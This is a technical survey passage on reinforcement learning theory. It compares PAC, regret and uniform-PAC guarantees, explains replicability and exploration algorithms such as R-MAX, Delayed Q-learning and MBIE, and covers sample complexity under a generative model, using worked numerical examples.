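| Loss of the policy returned, if it is the latest one | 0.09 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Share of the policies played that lose more than 0.1 | 1% | 1% | 25% |
| Episodes with a loss above 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 2,499 |
| Episodes with a loss above 0.05 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,999 |
| Regret | 1,391 | 1,000 | 993 |
| **If the pattern continues** | | | |
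| Regret after 1,000,000 episodes | 90,491 | 10,000 | 9,993 |
| Total episodes with a loss above 0.1 | 100 | No limit | 2,499 |
| Total episodes with a loss above 0.01 | No limit | No limit | 249,999 |
| Within a uniform-PAC bound of 25/ε² | No | No | Yes |

For best-policy identification with ε = 0.1, Plateau and Decline pass. Lapses fails because 10,000 is a square number, and one episode earlier it would have returned a perfect policy. Lapses and Decline have almost equal regret, although Lapses loses everything 100 times and Decline never does after its first few episodes. Dann and colleagues make the same point about drug treatment, where regret does not distinguish a few severe complications from many mild side effects. Decline has the most losses above 0.1. An operator who can tolerate a loss of 0.1 and wants few mistakes would do better with Plateau, even though only Decline satisfies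 the strictest criterion.

### From low regret to one good policy

An algorithm with low regret plays many policies, and some of them may be bad. To obtain a single policy, one can run it for T episodes and pick one of the T policies at random, each with equal probability. The expected loss of the chosen policy is the expected regret divided by T. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds ε with probability at most its mean divided by ε, so

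P(loss > ε) ≤ E[R(T)]/(εT).

The chosen policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 1−δ once the average regret is at most εδ. Chen and colleagues describe this as the error bound growing by a factor of 1/δ. If the expected total regret over T episodes is at most C√T, the condition holds when T ≥ C²/(ε²δ²), so the number of episodes needed grows by a factor of 1/δ².

If C = 10 and ε = 0.1, a failure probability of 0.01 requires 10^8 episodes, and one of 0.000001 requires 10^16. Markov's inequality uses so little information that it has to cover the worst case, in which the bad policies lose only slightly more than ε. The smaller their losses, the more bad policies a given regret allows.

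Repetition and testing reduce this price. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Run the algorithm long enough that a randomly chosen policy is good with some constant probability, such as 2/3.
2. Start again from scratch, and repeat this a number of times proportional to log(1/δ). Each repetition yields one candidate policy.
3. Estimate the value of every candidate by running it unchanged for a number of test episodes, and return the one with the best estimate.

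The probability that all m candidates are bad is at most (1/3)^m. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the same procedure with 3·log(1/δ) repetitions.

In the example, the candidates should be within 0.05 of optimal and the tests accurate to within 0.025. If at least one candidate meets this target and all the tests are this accurate, the winner is within 0.05 + 2 · 0.025 = 0.1 of optimal. One repetition takes 360,000 episodes. For δ = 0.01, split equally between the two kinds of failure, five repetitions are enough, and Hoeffding's inequality gives about 608,000 test episodes per candidate. The total is 4.8 million episodes instead of 100 million. For δ = 0.000001, it is about 25 million instead of 10^16. Testing takes most of the episodes, because both the number of candidates and the length of each test grow with log(1/δ). This is why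 the bound that Zamir and colleagues obtain contains a log²(1/δ) term, although for small ε and moderate δ a term proportional to log(1/δ) is larger.

A high-probability regret bound avoids the need for Markov's inequality. Suppose R(T) ≤ εT with probability at least 1−δ, and let the agent draw one of the T policies uniformly at random at the start of every future episode. The expected loss of this mixture is R(T)/T, so it is ε-optimal whenever the regret bound holds. However, the mixture is randomised, and the definition in Al-Marjani and colleagues requires a deterministic policy. With Lapses, a mixture of the first 10,000 policies would still lose everything in one episode out of 100.

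All these conversions require knowing in advance how large T must be. A worst-case regret bound can provide this because it depends only on known quantities such as S, A and H. Sharper bounds for easy environments depend on features of the environment that the agent doesn't know. Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that using such a bound anyway can be badly misleading. In an MDP they construct with many optimal actions, one algorithm's average regret falls below εδ after a number of episodes that grows only with the logarithm of SA. But any algorithm that must return an ε-optimal policy with probability 1−δ in every MDP needs at least SA·log(1/(4δ))/(16ε²) episodes there on average, so an agent can act well long before it has enough evidence to guarantee that it does.

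### From few mistakes to low regret, and back

The return-and-stop guarantee also bounds the number of mistakes. If an agent returns an ε-optimal policy after τ episodes and follows it from then on, it makes at most τ mistakes. But it may lose almost ε in every later episode, as Plateau does. According to Dann and colleagues, many PAC algorithms behave this way in practice because they are designed to stop learning once their policy is good enough. Their regret then grows in proportion to T.

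If T is known in advance, one can choose ε to suit it. With at most C/ε² mistakes, each costing at most H, the regret is at most

CH/ε² + εT.

Reducing ε increases the first term and decreases the second. The best compromise is to set ε proportional to T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). Dann and colleagues show that a PAC bound of this form cannot guarantee regret of a lower order. At a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, so regret of order T^(2/3) is ten times as large if the constants are equal.

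Conversely, low regret does not limit the number of mistakes. Lapses has regret of about 10√T, yet it never stops having episodes in which it loses everything. Any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, allows this, because an algorithm can play its worst policy once each time the bound rises by another 10. Well-known algorithms do something similar, though less extreme. For example, UCBVI's confidence intervals widen with the logarithm of the number of episodes. If the agent stops trying an action, that action's interval slowly widens until the action looks worth another try, so the agent returns to every action infinitely often.

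A PAC guarantee conflicts with keeping expected regret sublinear, as Dann and colleagues prove with two buttons. The first button pays 1 with probability 0.55. The second pays 1 with probability 0.5 in environment M₁ and 0.6 in M₂. Suppose that in M₁ an algorithm has a 95 per cent chance of pressing the second button at most 50 times ever. Each result of the second button is at least 0.8 times as likely in M₂ as in M₁, so any history with at most 50 such presses is at least 0.8^50 (about 0.000014) times as likely. So in M₂ there is a chance of at least 0.000013 that the algorithm stops pressing the second button, which is the better one there, after at most 50 presses. It then loses an average of 0.05 in every later episode, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes T, though very slowly.

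To avoid this, an algorithm would have to press the second button infinitely often in M₁, and then no finite limit on mistakes could hold there for ε below 0.05. So no algorithm can combine a finite PAC bound for small ε with expected regret that grows more slowly than T in every environment. The conflict arises because a PAC guarantee excludes rare failed runs, while the losses in those runs keep adding to expected regret indefinitely. If the number of episodes is known in advance, the conflict matters little, because one can set δ to about 1/T, and the failed runs then add at most δHT, or about H, to the expected regret.

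### What uniform-PAC adds

Uniform-PAC implies convergence. In all but a fraction δ of runs, for every ε above zero, only finitely many episodes have a loss above ε, so the losses tend to zero and the agent's policies approach optimality. Fixing any one ε gives an ordinary PAC bound.

The regret bound takes one more step. Suppose N_ε is at most C/ε² for every ε. For a given T, regret is largest if the agent has as many large losses as the bound allows, then as many slightly smaller ones, and so on. Losses below some level e contribute at most eT in total. Adding up what the larger ones can contribute above that level gives at most the integral of C/ε² from e to H, which is less than C/e. With e = √(C/T), the two parts are equal and

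R(T) ≤ 2√(CT).

For Decline, C is 25, and the formula gives 1,000 after 10,000 episodes, while the actual regret is 993. Unlike the conversion from an ordinary PAC bound, this one loses nothing important, because it uses the limits at all accuracies instead of only one.

An algorithm with a uniform-PAC guarantee can never stop using new data, so its confidence intervals must stay valid for an unlimited number of updates. Dann and colleagues achieve this with intervals whose width shrinks like √(log log n / n) after n observations. Their algorithm, UBEV, was the first with a non-trivial uniform-PAC bound. They define the criterion only for episodic problems.

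Uniform-PAC still does not restrict when the mistakes occur. A bound of 25/ε² allows a loss of 1 in the millionth episode if losses of this size have been rare before. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a stricter criterion that bounds the loss at every time t by a function of t and δ. A near-optimal guarantee of this kind implies a near-optimal uniform-PAC bound, but the reverse does not always hold. Both criteria still conflict with expected regret.

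### The same policy on a second run

None of these criteria requires an algorithm to return the same policy twice. If two actions are equally good, chance determines which one looks better in the data, and either choice is correct. With 100 independent ties like this, the algorithm could return any of 2^100 policies. Someone who repeats a published experiment could get an equally good policy that behaves quite differently.

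No algorithm can rule this out completely. Suppose one button pays with probability 0.5 and the other with a fixed probability p between 0.4 and 0.6. With ε = 0.05, the algorithm must nearly always return the first button when p = 0.4 and the second when p = 0.6. The probability of returning each button changes continuously with p, so at some value in between, the algorithm returns each button half the time.

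In *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call an algorithm weakly k-list replicable if, for every MDP, there is a list of at most k policies, determined by the MDP alone, such that with probability at least 1−δ the returned policy is ε-optimal and on the list. The strong version extends the list requirement to the entire sequence of policies that the agent executes, together with the one it returns. The strong version matters in a clinical trial, where the policies executed during learning determine how patients are treated.

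Their main results are algorithms with lists of order S²AH² for the weak version and S³AH³ for the strong one. They also prove that, if ε and δ are small enough, every algorithm needs a list of at least order SAH. For 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, there are 10^1000 deterministic policies. Leaving out constants, the weak version's list has 10 million entries, and the lower bound is about 1,700. Ten million policies are too many to inspect, so the result is useful mainly because it shows that instability need not grow exponentially.

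The method for the weak version works with any PAC algorithm and calls it SH times. To choose actions, it draws a tolerance at random, goes through the actions in each state in a fixed order, and takes the first whose estimated value is within that tolerance of the best. Noise in the estimates changes the choice only if the tolerance falls very close to the true gap in value between an action and the best one. This is unlikely for a random tolerance, and becomes less likely as the estimates get more accurate. A further procedure tests which states the agent can reach often enough to matter, so that the method doesn't base choices on states it has almost no data about.

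Replicability requires much more data, because the estimation error must shrink in proportion to δ to keep the chance of an unlucky tolerance below δ. The number of samples therefore grows polynomially with 1/δ instead of logarithmically. Repetition and testing removed such a polynomial factor earlier, but they would not obviously help here, because picking the winner of a noisy test makes the result depend on chance again. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish their criterion from ρ-replicability, under which two runs with the same random seed must agree with probability at least 1−ρ. Such an algorithm may still return a different policy for every seed, so a laboratory that doesn't know the original seed could get any of exponentially many results.

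## Exploring an unknown environment efficiently

An agent can meet a PAC guarantee only if it seeks out the experience it lacks. Acting at random is not enough, as the corridor of doors described earlier shows. The combination lock is the same problem without episodes. Its S states form a chain. In each state, one action moves the agent to the next state, and every other action sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of 1 only when it takes the correct action in the last state, and then it returns to the start.

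With 2 actions and 20 states, an agent that acts at random must choose 20 correct actions in a row to open the lock, which takes 2 + 2² + … + 2^20 = 2,097,150 steps on average. With 10 actions it takes about 10^20. An agent that explores methodically, as in the corridor, needs at most 230 steps with 2 actions and 1,910 with 10. It needs this many if it tries the correct action last in every state, because after each failure it has to walk from the start back to the state where it failed. Some of this walking is unavoidable. Langford, in *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs*, uses the same lock to show that no algorithm with a guarantee for all MDPs can explore in fewer than order SAT steps, where T is the number of steps that matter.

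Many practical algorithms act greedily, choosing the action with the highest estimated value, except on a small fraction β of steps, when they act at random. This does not help with the lock. Langford, in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a theorem that in some MDPs such an agent needs order A^S exploratory steps with probability at least 1/2. Until the lock first opens, the agent has seen no reward that could guide its greedy choices. In a lock, these choices can also undo productive exploration for a very long time, as Liu and Brunskill (2018) point out. For example, if each wrong action gives a tiny reward, a greedy agent with 2 actions and β = 0.1 moves forward with probability only 0.05 per step and needs about 10^26 steps to make 20 forward moves in a row. Random exploration suffices in some easier environments, but a PAC guarantee must also cover the lock.

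### From E3 to R-MAX

Kearns and Singh's E3 algorithm (Explicit Explore or Exploit) gave the first polynomial guarantee for general MDPs without resets. In an unknown state, E3 takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough, it treats the state as known. Whenever it reaches a known state, it solves two planning problems on its model of the known states. In the first, unknown states give no reward, so the solution is the best policy that relies on known states alone. In the second, the only reward is for reaching an unknown state. If the first policy's value is close to the best achievable, E3 follows that policy. Otherwise, it follows the second policy to explore. The simplest version needs the best achievable value as an input, a requirement that Kearns and Singh later remove.

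Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, replaced the two plans with one. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, describe a version for discounted rewards, which works as follows:

1. For each state-action pair, R-MAX counts the visits and records the rewards and next states. After m visits the pair is known, and R-MAX ignores any further data about it.
2. It builds a model. Known pairs have their average rewards and observed transition frequencies. Every unknown pair has the value 1/(1−γ), as if it led to the maximum reward at every step from then on.
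3. It computes the best policy in this model by value iteration.
4. It follows that policy until another pair becomes known, then returns to step 2.

The lock is deterministic, so m = 1 is enough. At γ = 0.99, an unknown pair has a value of 100. If the nearest one is in state 20, 19 steps from the start, going there is worth 100 · 0.99^19 ≈ 82.6. The known actions earn nothing, so the agent walks the 19 steps. It opens the lock within the 230 steps calculated above, without a separate exploration rule.

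R-MAX may not explore everything. Suppose rewards are at most 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent already knows how to earn 0.9 at every step, which is worth 90. An unknown state-action pair that lies 11 unrewarded steps away is worth at most 100 · 0.99^11 ≈ 89.5. The agent rightly never goes there, because even the best outcome would be worse than what it has.

Brafman and Tennenholtz designed R-MAX for games against an opponent, where an agent cannot simply decide to explore because the opponent also influences which states it reaches. An R-MAX agent follows the best policy in its optimistic model, often without knowing whether it is exploring or exploiting. They proved that this either earns near-optimal reward or leads to learning. Such optimism was already common in practice, and their paper justified it formally.

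### Either near-optimal or likely to learn

The proof that R-MAX makes few mistakes must show that the agent's model of known state-action pairs is good enough to plan with, that an agent performing badly is likely to reach an unknown pair soon, and that the agent cannot reach unknown pairs too often.

The simulation lemma, introduced earlier, covers the accuracy of the model. A short proof starts from an identity in Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*. Let w(x,a) be the expected discounted number of visits to the pair (x,a) if the agent starts in state s and follows policy π. With hats for the model's probabilities and values, and the true rewards in both,

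V^π(s) − V̂^π(s) = γ · Σ w(x,a) · Σ (P(s′|x,a) − P̂(s′|x,a)) · V̂^π(s′),

where the first sum runs over pairs and the second over next states. If the probabilities for a pair are off by ε_T in total absolute difference, the model has put ε_T/2 of the probability in the wrong place. Values differ by at most 1/(1−γ), so the inner sum is at most ε_T/(2(1−γ)). The visits w add up to 1/(1−γ). The total error is therefore at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)²), the bound stated earlier.

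For the next step, let H be the number of steps after which discounted rewards are negligible, and let p be the probability that the agent meets an unknown pair within the next H steps. The value that R-MAX computes for its own policy is at least V*, apart from a small error, because the model makes unknown pairs at least as good as they really are. While the agent stays on known pairs, this computed value is also nearly correct, and the policy does not change. If the agent meets an unknown pair, the computed value may be too high by up to 1/(1−γ). If the small errors add up to at most ε/2, then

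V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε/2 + p/(1−γ),

where V(s) is the true value of the agent's behaviour, including everything it will learn later. If the agent is not ε-optimal, p must be greater than ε(1−γ)/2. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, a mistaken agent has a chance of more than 1 in 2,000 of meeting an unknown pair within H steps. Kearns and Singh proved a similar dichotomy for E3. Either some policy earns near-optimal reward within the known states, or some policy is likely enough to leave them.

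The last step is a pigeonhole argument. Each pair remains unknown for at most m visits, so the agent can visit unknown pairs at most SAm times in total. From each mistaken step, the agent has a chance of at least ε(1−γ)/2 of visiting an unknown pair within H steps, and up to H mistaken steps can lead to the same visit. So if the agent made many more than SAm · H · 2/(ε(1−γ)) mistakes, it would almost certainly have used up all of these visits.

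### Where the factors come from

We still have to choose m. For a value error of order ε, the simulation lemma requires ε_T to be of order ε(1−γ)². Estimating a distribution over S next states to a total error of ε_T takes on the order of S/ε_T² samples, so m is of order S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴). The table shows the factors multiplied together for 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, without constants and logarithms.

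| Factor | Order | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs | SA | 10^3 |
| Visits before a pair is known | S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) | 10^12 |
| Stretches of H steps per visit to an unknown pair | 1/(ε(1−γ)) | 10^3 |
| Steps per stretch | 1/(1−γ) | 10^2 |
| Mistaken steps in total | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | 10^20 |

In the original analysis of E3, the agent needs even more data, and the number of visits before a state is known grows with the fourth power of both S and 1/ε.

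The bound is so large partly because it covers the worst case at each stage, including an environment in which the agent performs badly for a long time with only a 1 in 2,000 chance per stretch of learning anything. In the lock, the agent is certain to reach an unknown pair within 20 steps. One factor of S disappears if every action has only a few possible next states. Prior knowledge can also reduce the bound. Suppose the designer gives an upper limit U(s,a) on the value of each pair that is tighter than 1/(1−γ). Strehl and colleagues prove that the agent will then, with high probability, never try a pair whose limit is more than ε below V*(s). Only the remaining pairs count towards the bound.

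A mistake bound concerns expected future rewards and does not directly describe the rewards an agent actually collects. Strehl and Littman (2008) connect the two in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*. At each step of a long run, they take V* in the agent's current state and subtract the discounted reward the agent received from that step to the end of the run. They prove that for any PAC-MDP algorithm, meaning one with a polynomial mistake bound, the average of these differences is below ε with high probability if the run is long enough. The required length is also polynomial.

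### Learning without a model

R-MAX stores up to S²A transition frequencies. Delayed Q-learning, which Strehl, Littman and three colleagues introduced in 2006, stores only a few numbers for each state-action pair, including an estimated value Q(s,a). It was the first model-free algorithm proved to be PAC-MDP. All the estimates start at 1/(1−γ), and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. After m visits to a pair, the algorithm averages, over those visits, the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. If this average is at least 2ε₁ below the current estimate, the algorithm replaces the estimate with the average plus ε₁. The added ε₁ keeps the estimates optimistic despite sampling errors. Otherwise, it leaves the estimate alone, and if no other estimate changed while it was collecting the data, it stops collecting data on that pair until one does.

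The estimate for each state-action pair starts at 1/(1−γ) and cannot fall below zero. Every successful update lowers it by at least ε₁, so a pair can have at most 1/((1−γ)ε₁) successful updates. One-step errors add up over the effective horizon, so ε₁ has to be of order ε(1−γ), and Strehl and colleagues set it to ε(1−γ)/3. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, each estimate starts at 100 and can change at most 300,000 times.

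The proof follows the same steps as for R-MAX, except that an "unknown" pair is now one whose estimate is still clearly too high. Because each update needs only an average of numbers up to about 1/(1−γ), m is of order 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴), without the factor S. The number of updates contributes SA/(ε(1−γ)²), and the chance and length of each stretch contribute 1/(ε(1−γ)²), as before. Multiplying the three gives

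SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸).

R-MAX learns an entire distribution once for each state-action pair, whereas Delayed Q-learning learns a single average but has to relearn it each time the estimates change. Delayed Q-learning has a lower bound than R-MAX only if the number of states, S, is greater than 1/(ε(1−γ)²), which is 100,000 in the example. With 100 states, its bound is 10^23 mistaken steps, a thousand times that of R-MAX.

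The linear growth in S was still surprising, because an MDP has about S²A transition probabilities. For large S, an agent can learn to act well from less experience than it would need to estimate them all. Langford says the required exploration is proportional to the size of the solution policy rather than the size of the environment's dynamics. Despite the algorithm's good bound, Strehl and Littman report that model-based methods with confidence intervals greatly outperformed it in practice.

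### A bonus that shrinks with experience

R-MAX's fixed threshold wastes data, because the algorithm treats a state-action pair as completely unknown until its m-th visit and as fully known afterwards. Suppose there is a single state with two buttons, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, and that m is large enough to estimate each probability to within 0.05 with 99.9 per cent confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, m is about 1,520. R-MAX therefore presses the bad button 1,520 times, although its average is clearly lower long before that.

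Interval estimation uses the partial information by taking the action whose confidence interval has the highest upper end, as in the ORLC algorithm described earlier. At the same confidence, the upper end after n presses is the average plus 1.95/√n. Once the agent knows the good button well, it stops pressing the bad one when the bad button's upper end, 0.1 + 1.95/√n, falls below 0.6. This takes about 16 presses of the bad button if the averages are close to the true probabilities.

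Model-based interval estimation (MBIE), which Strehl and Littman analyse, extends this idea to MDPs. It places confidence intervals around each pair's average reward and transition frequencies, and plans in the most favourable MDP that fits within them. A simpler variant, MBIE-EB, plans with the observed frequencies and adds an exploration bonus to the reward:

Q(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + β/√n(s,a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′).

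Here r̂ is the average reward, n(s,a) is the number of visits, and β is a constant that sets the level of confidence. Because the bonus is part of the Bellman equation, uncertainty about a distant state-action pair raises the value of every state that leads to it. In the combination lock, an agent will therefore walk the whole chain to collect a large bonus at the end. It would not do this if the bonus affected only its choice in the current state.

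In the worst case, this is no better than a threshold. The bounds for MBIE and MBIE-EB are still of order S²A in the size of the environment. Rao and Whiteson find that R-MAX performs poorly in practice because it explores each state essentially at random until it has enough data there, while MBIE has a weaker sample complexity bound and needs careful tuning. Nevertheless, most later algorithms, including the episodic methods discussed below, use bonuses or intervals.

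### Tighter mistake bounds

No method can guarantee many fewer than SA/ε² mistakes. Strehl and colleagues show this with an environment where one action in each state gives a reward of 0.5 + ε. The others give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, except that one of them may do so with probability 0.5 + 2ε. After each choice, the agent moves to a random state. The agent needs on the order of 1/ε² trials to tell the two probabilities apart, and learning about one action in one state doesn't help with any other state-action pair. Their proof assumes a deterministic agent that changes its policy only in the state it has just visited. Lattimore and Hutter removed these restrictions and accounted for the horizon, which gives the lower bound of order SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) mentioned earlier.

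Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, reduced the growth in S to linear while still learning a model. R-MAX needs order S samples per pair because its transition frequencies have to be accurate for every value function it might later compute. Mormax, their modified version, needs accuracy only for the value functions that occur during learning. It collects a fresh batch of m samples for a pair and checks them against values computed before the batch began, so the samples cannot have influenced those values. As a result, m depends only logarithmically on S. To keep the number of updates small, Mormax considers another update only if the estimated value of the pair has dropped enough since the last one, and rejects updates that would raise it.

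Szita and Szepesvári's bound for Mormax is of order SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶), or 10^17 in the example. They assume that the agent knows the rewards, but say that the bound would be the same if it had to learn them. Their paper gives no proof of the lemma that converts the number of updates into a number of mistakes. Mormax discards its old samples after each batch. The proof requires this, but they consider it wasteful in practice.

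Lattimore and Hutter reached the cubic dependence on the effective horizon with a variant of the UCRL algorithm. Like MBIE, it plans in the most favourable MDP within its confidence intervals. Most of the improvement comes from two changes in the analysis.

An agent can manage with fewer visits to each state if its error bounds use the variance. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step and the agent has a less than 1 per cent chance of leaving it at each step. At γ = 0.99, an error in this probability can change the state's value by about 10,000 times as much, so keeping the value error to 0.1 requires knowing the probability to within 0.00001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes about 10^10 visits with Hoeffding's inequality. It takes only 10^8 with Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, because the variance of such a rare event is less than 0.01. In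 general, this saves one factor of 1/(1−γ).

The second is to require less data for pairs that matter less. In R-MAX, a pair that the agent reaches in only one stretch out of 2,000 needs as many visits as any other, which is why the bound contains the factor 1/(ε(1−γ)). Lattimore and Hutter make the requirement proportional to w, the expected number of discounted visits to the pair under the current policy. A pair with w = 10 needs ten times as many visits as one with w = 1, but also receives about ten times as many per stretch. Each pair therefore needs about 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) stretches, however often the policy reaches it. The analysis ignores pairs with w below ε(1−γ)/(4S), because all of them together can change the value by at most ε/4. With SA pairs and 1/(1−γ) steps per stretch, the total is

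SA/(ε²(1−γ)³),

which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

This result requires that each action has at most two possible next states, and that the agent knows which two. Without that assumption, the bound in Lattimore and Hutter's first version has an additional factor of S. The published version drops the assumption, and its bound grows linearly with the number of non-zero transition probabilities. That bound is therefore close to optimal if each action can lead to only a few states, but not if an action can lead to almost any state.

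### Progress since 2012

Later work on mistake bounds focused on model-free methods. *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP* (2019) added a confidence bonus to Q-learning and obtained a bound of SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁷), which improves on Delayed Q-learning's dependence on both ε and the horizon. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced UCB-Multistage, which has a bound of order SA/(ε²(1−γ)^5.5) for every ε, and UCB-Multistage-Advantage, which matches the lower bound only if ε is smaller than some inverse polynomial in S, A and 1/(1−γ).

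Q-learning relies mainly on recent samples because old ones reflect outdated value estimates, and averaging over fewer samples makes its estimates noisier. The second algorithm, by Zhang and colleagues, has to reduce this noise to reach the optimal rate. It first learns a rough reference value function and keeps it fixed. It then uses recent samples to estimate only the difference between the current values and the reference, which is small and therefore less noisy to average. Learning the reference takes an initial amount of data that does not depend on ε, and this burn-in is negligible only when ε is very small.

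The table compares the bounds for the same example as before, again without constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Order of mistaken steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | 10^23 |
| R-MAX | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | 10^20 |
| Q-learning with a confidence bonus | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁷) | 10^19 |
| Mormax | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶) | 10^17 |
| UCB-Multistage | SA/(ε²(1−γ)^5.5) | 10^16 |
| UCRL variant, any transitions | S²A/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 10^13 |
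| UCRL variant, two known next states | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 10^11 |
| UCB-Multistage-Advantage | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | Needs a smaller ε |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 10^11 |

At γ = 0.99, Lattimore and Hutter's general bound is lower than the most recent one, that of UCB-Multistage, for any S up to 100,000. None of the algorithms in the table matches the lower bound for every finite MDP and every ε. In 2023, *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, which bounds regret instead of mistakes, considerably reduced the burn-in's dependence on S and A. How far the burn-in's dependence on the effective horizon can be reduced remained open.

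The basic idea of R-MAX is still in use. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) combines exploration bonuses with artificial transitions to a state of maximum reward, much like the fictitious state in Brafman and Tennenholtz's original algorithm. The resulting algorithm achieves the best possible dependence on ε in a class of environments that can have too many states to store in a table.

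*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) adapts R-MAX to rewards that depend on the past, for example when a robot earns a reward at a door only if it has already picked up the key. With S states, A actions and Q stages that summarize the relevant past, plain R-MAX has to treat every combination of state and stage as a separate state, which gives SAQ state-action pairs to learn. The robot's actions move it in the same way at every stage, so the paper's algorithm, QR-MAX, learns the movements and the changes of stage separately. This reduces the number of things to learn to order SA + SQ. With 225 states, 4 actions and 8 stages, there are 2,700 things to learn instead of 7,200.

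## How many samples are needed when any state can be queried

An exploring agent spends much of its experience reaching states it still needs to learn about. With a generative model, it can query those states directly. In the combination lock with 20 states and 2 actions, an agent without a generative model may need 230 steps. An agent with one needs 40 queries, one per state-action pair, if it knows that the lock is deterministic. When transitions are random, the agent also has to estimate their probabilities, and a generative model lets us study how many samples that takes separately from the steps spent reaching states. For discounted MDPs with known rewards, the number is of order SA/((1−γ)³ε²), times a logarithmic factor.

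### Planning in an estimated environment

The simplest method that achieves this is the plug-in method, also called empirical planning:

1. For each of the SA state-action pairs, the learner draws n next states from the simulator.
2. It takes the observed frequencies as transition probabilities. Together with the known rewards, they form the empirical MDP.
3. It computes an optimal policy for the empirical MDP, for example by value iteration, and returns it.

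The learner uses SAn samples in total. It chooses n in advance, regardless of what the samples show, so the sampling is non-adaptive.

For the recycling robot, only searching has a random effect. Suppose the learner simulates ten searches and the battery drains in three of them, although the true probability is 0.2. In the empirical MDP, a high battery is worth 7.87 instead of 8.47. The best policy is still to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low, so the learner returns an optimal policy despite the error. It would choose a different policy only if the battery drained in at least nine of the ten simulations, which has a probability of about 4 in a million. However, a guarantee must also cover environments where the actions are much closer in value.

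### A first bound, with two factors too many

Let π̂ be the returned policy and π* an optimal one, and write V̂ for values in the empirical MDP. Because π̂ is the best policy in the empirical MDP,

V* − V^π̂ ≤ (V^π* − V̂^π*) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂).

The loss is therefore at most the sum of two evaluation errors, one for each policy.

For a fixed policy π, V^π is a fixed list of S numbers between 0 and 1/(1−γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, its average over n sampled next states differs from its expected value by order 1/((1−γ)√n). This error can occur at every step, and the errors add up to order 1/((1−γ)²√n) over the effective horizon. To reduce the total error to ε, the learner needs n of order 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²).

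The returned policy is not fixed, because it depends on the samples. A crude solution is to make the evaluation accurate for all A^S deterministic policies at once. By the union bound, this adds S·log A to the logarithm, and it is enough to have

n = 2γ² · (S·log A + log(2S/δ)) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²).

The total is then of order S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²), apart from logarithms. This is too high by one factor of 1/(1−γ) and one factor of S.

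### Uncertainty cannot be large at every step

The extra factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from assuming that the value of the next state can vary over the full range at every step. By Bernstein's inequality, the error at one step is of order σ/√n when n is large, where σ is the standard deviation of that value. At γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, and σ can be as high as 50, for example when a coin flip decides whether the next state is worth 100 or 0. But the agent can face such a gamble only once, because its future rewards are fixed afterwards.

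Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning*, used an equation that makes this precise. Consider the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent actually collects in one run. Its mean is V^π, and its variance satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

Var(s) = γ²σ²(s) + γ² · Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) · Var(s′).

The variances of the individual steps, suitably discounted, therefore add up to the variance of the whole run. At γ = 0.99, the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 100, so its variance is at most 2,500. If we treat the effective horizon as 100 steps of equal weight, the sum of the standard deviations is largest when the variance is spread evenly, with a variance of 25 and a σ of 5 at each step. That sum is 500, compared with 100 · 50 = 5,000 under the first bound. Because the error is ten times smaller, the learner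 needs 100 times fewer samples, which is the missing factor of 1/(1−γ).

Some environments come close to this limit. In the mistaken model from the simulation-lemma example, where the agent has a 1 per cent chance per step of losing all future reward, σ is about 5 in the rewarding state and the discounted visits add up to about 50, so the total is about 250. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used similar states that mostly lead back to themselves to argue that no method can improve on the third power of 1/(1−γ). Before their work, the best upper bound for finding a policy contained the sixth power and the best lower bound contained the second. At γ = 0.99, these powers differ by a factor of 100 million.

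### The model can be wrong in most of its entries

An MDP has about S²A transition probabilities, so a number of samples proportional to SA cannot determine them all accurately. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and the learner draws 100 samples. About 37 of the states will not appear, and the observed frequencies will differ from the true probabilities by about 0.73 in total absolute difference. At γ = 0.9, the simulation lemma then guarantees only that the error in values is at most 33, although no value exceeds 10.

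Planning, however, needs only the average value of the next state. If values lie between 0 and 10, the average over 100 samples has a standard error of at most 0.5, because the errors from states sampled too often largely cancel those from states sampled too rarely. This bound holds even with a million possible next states.

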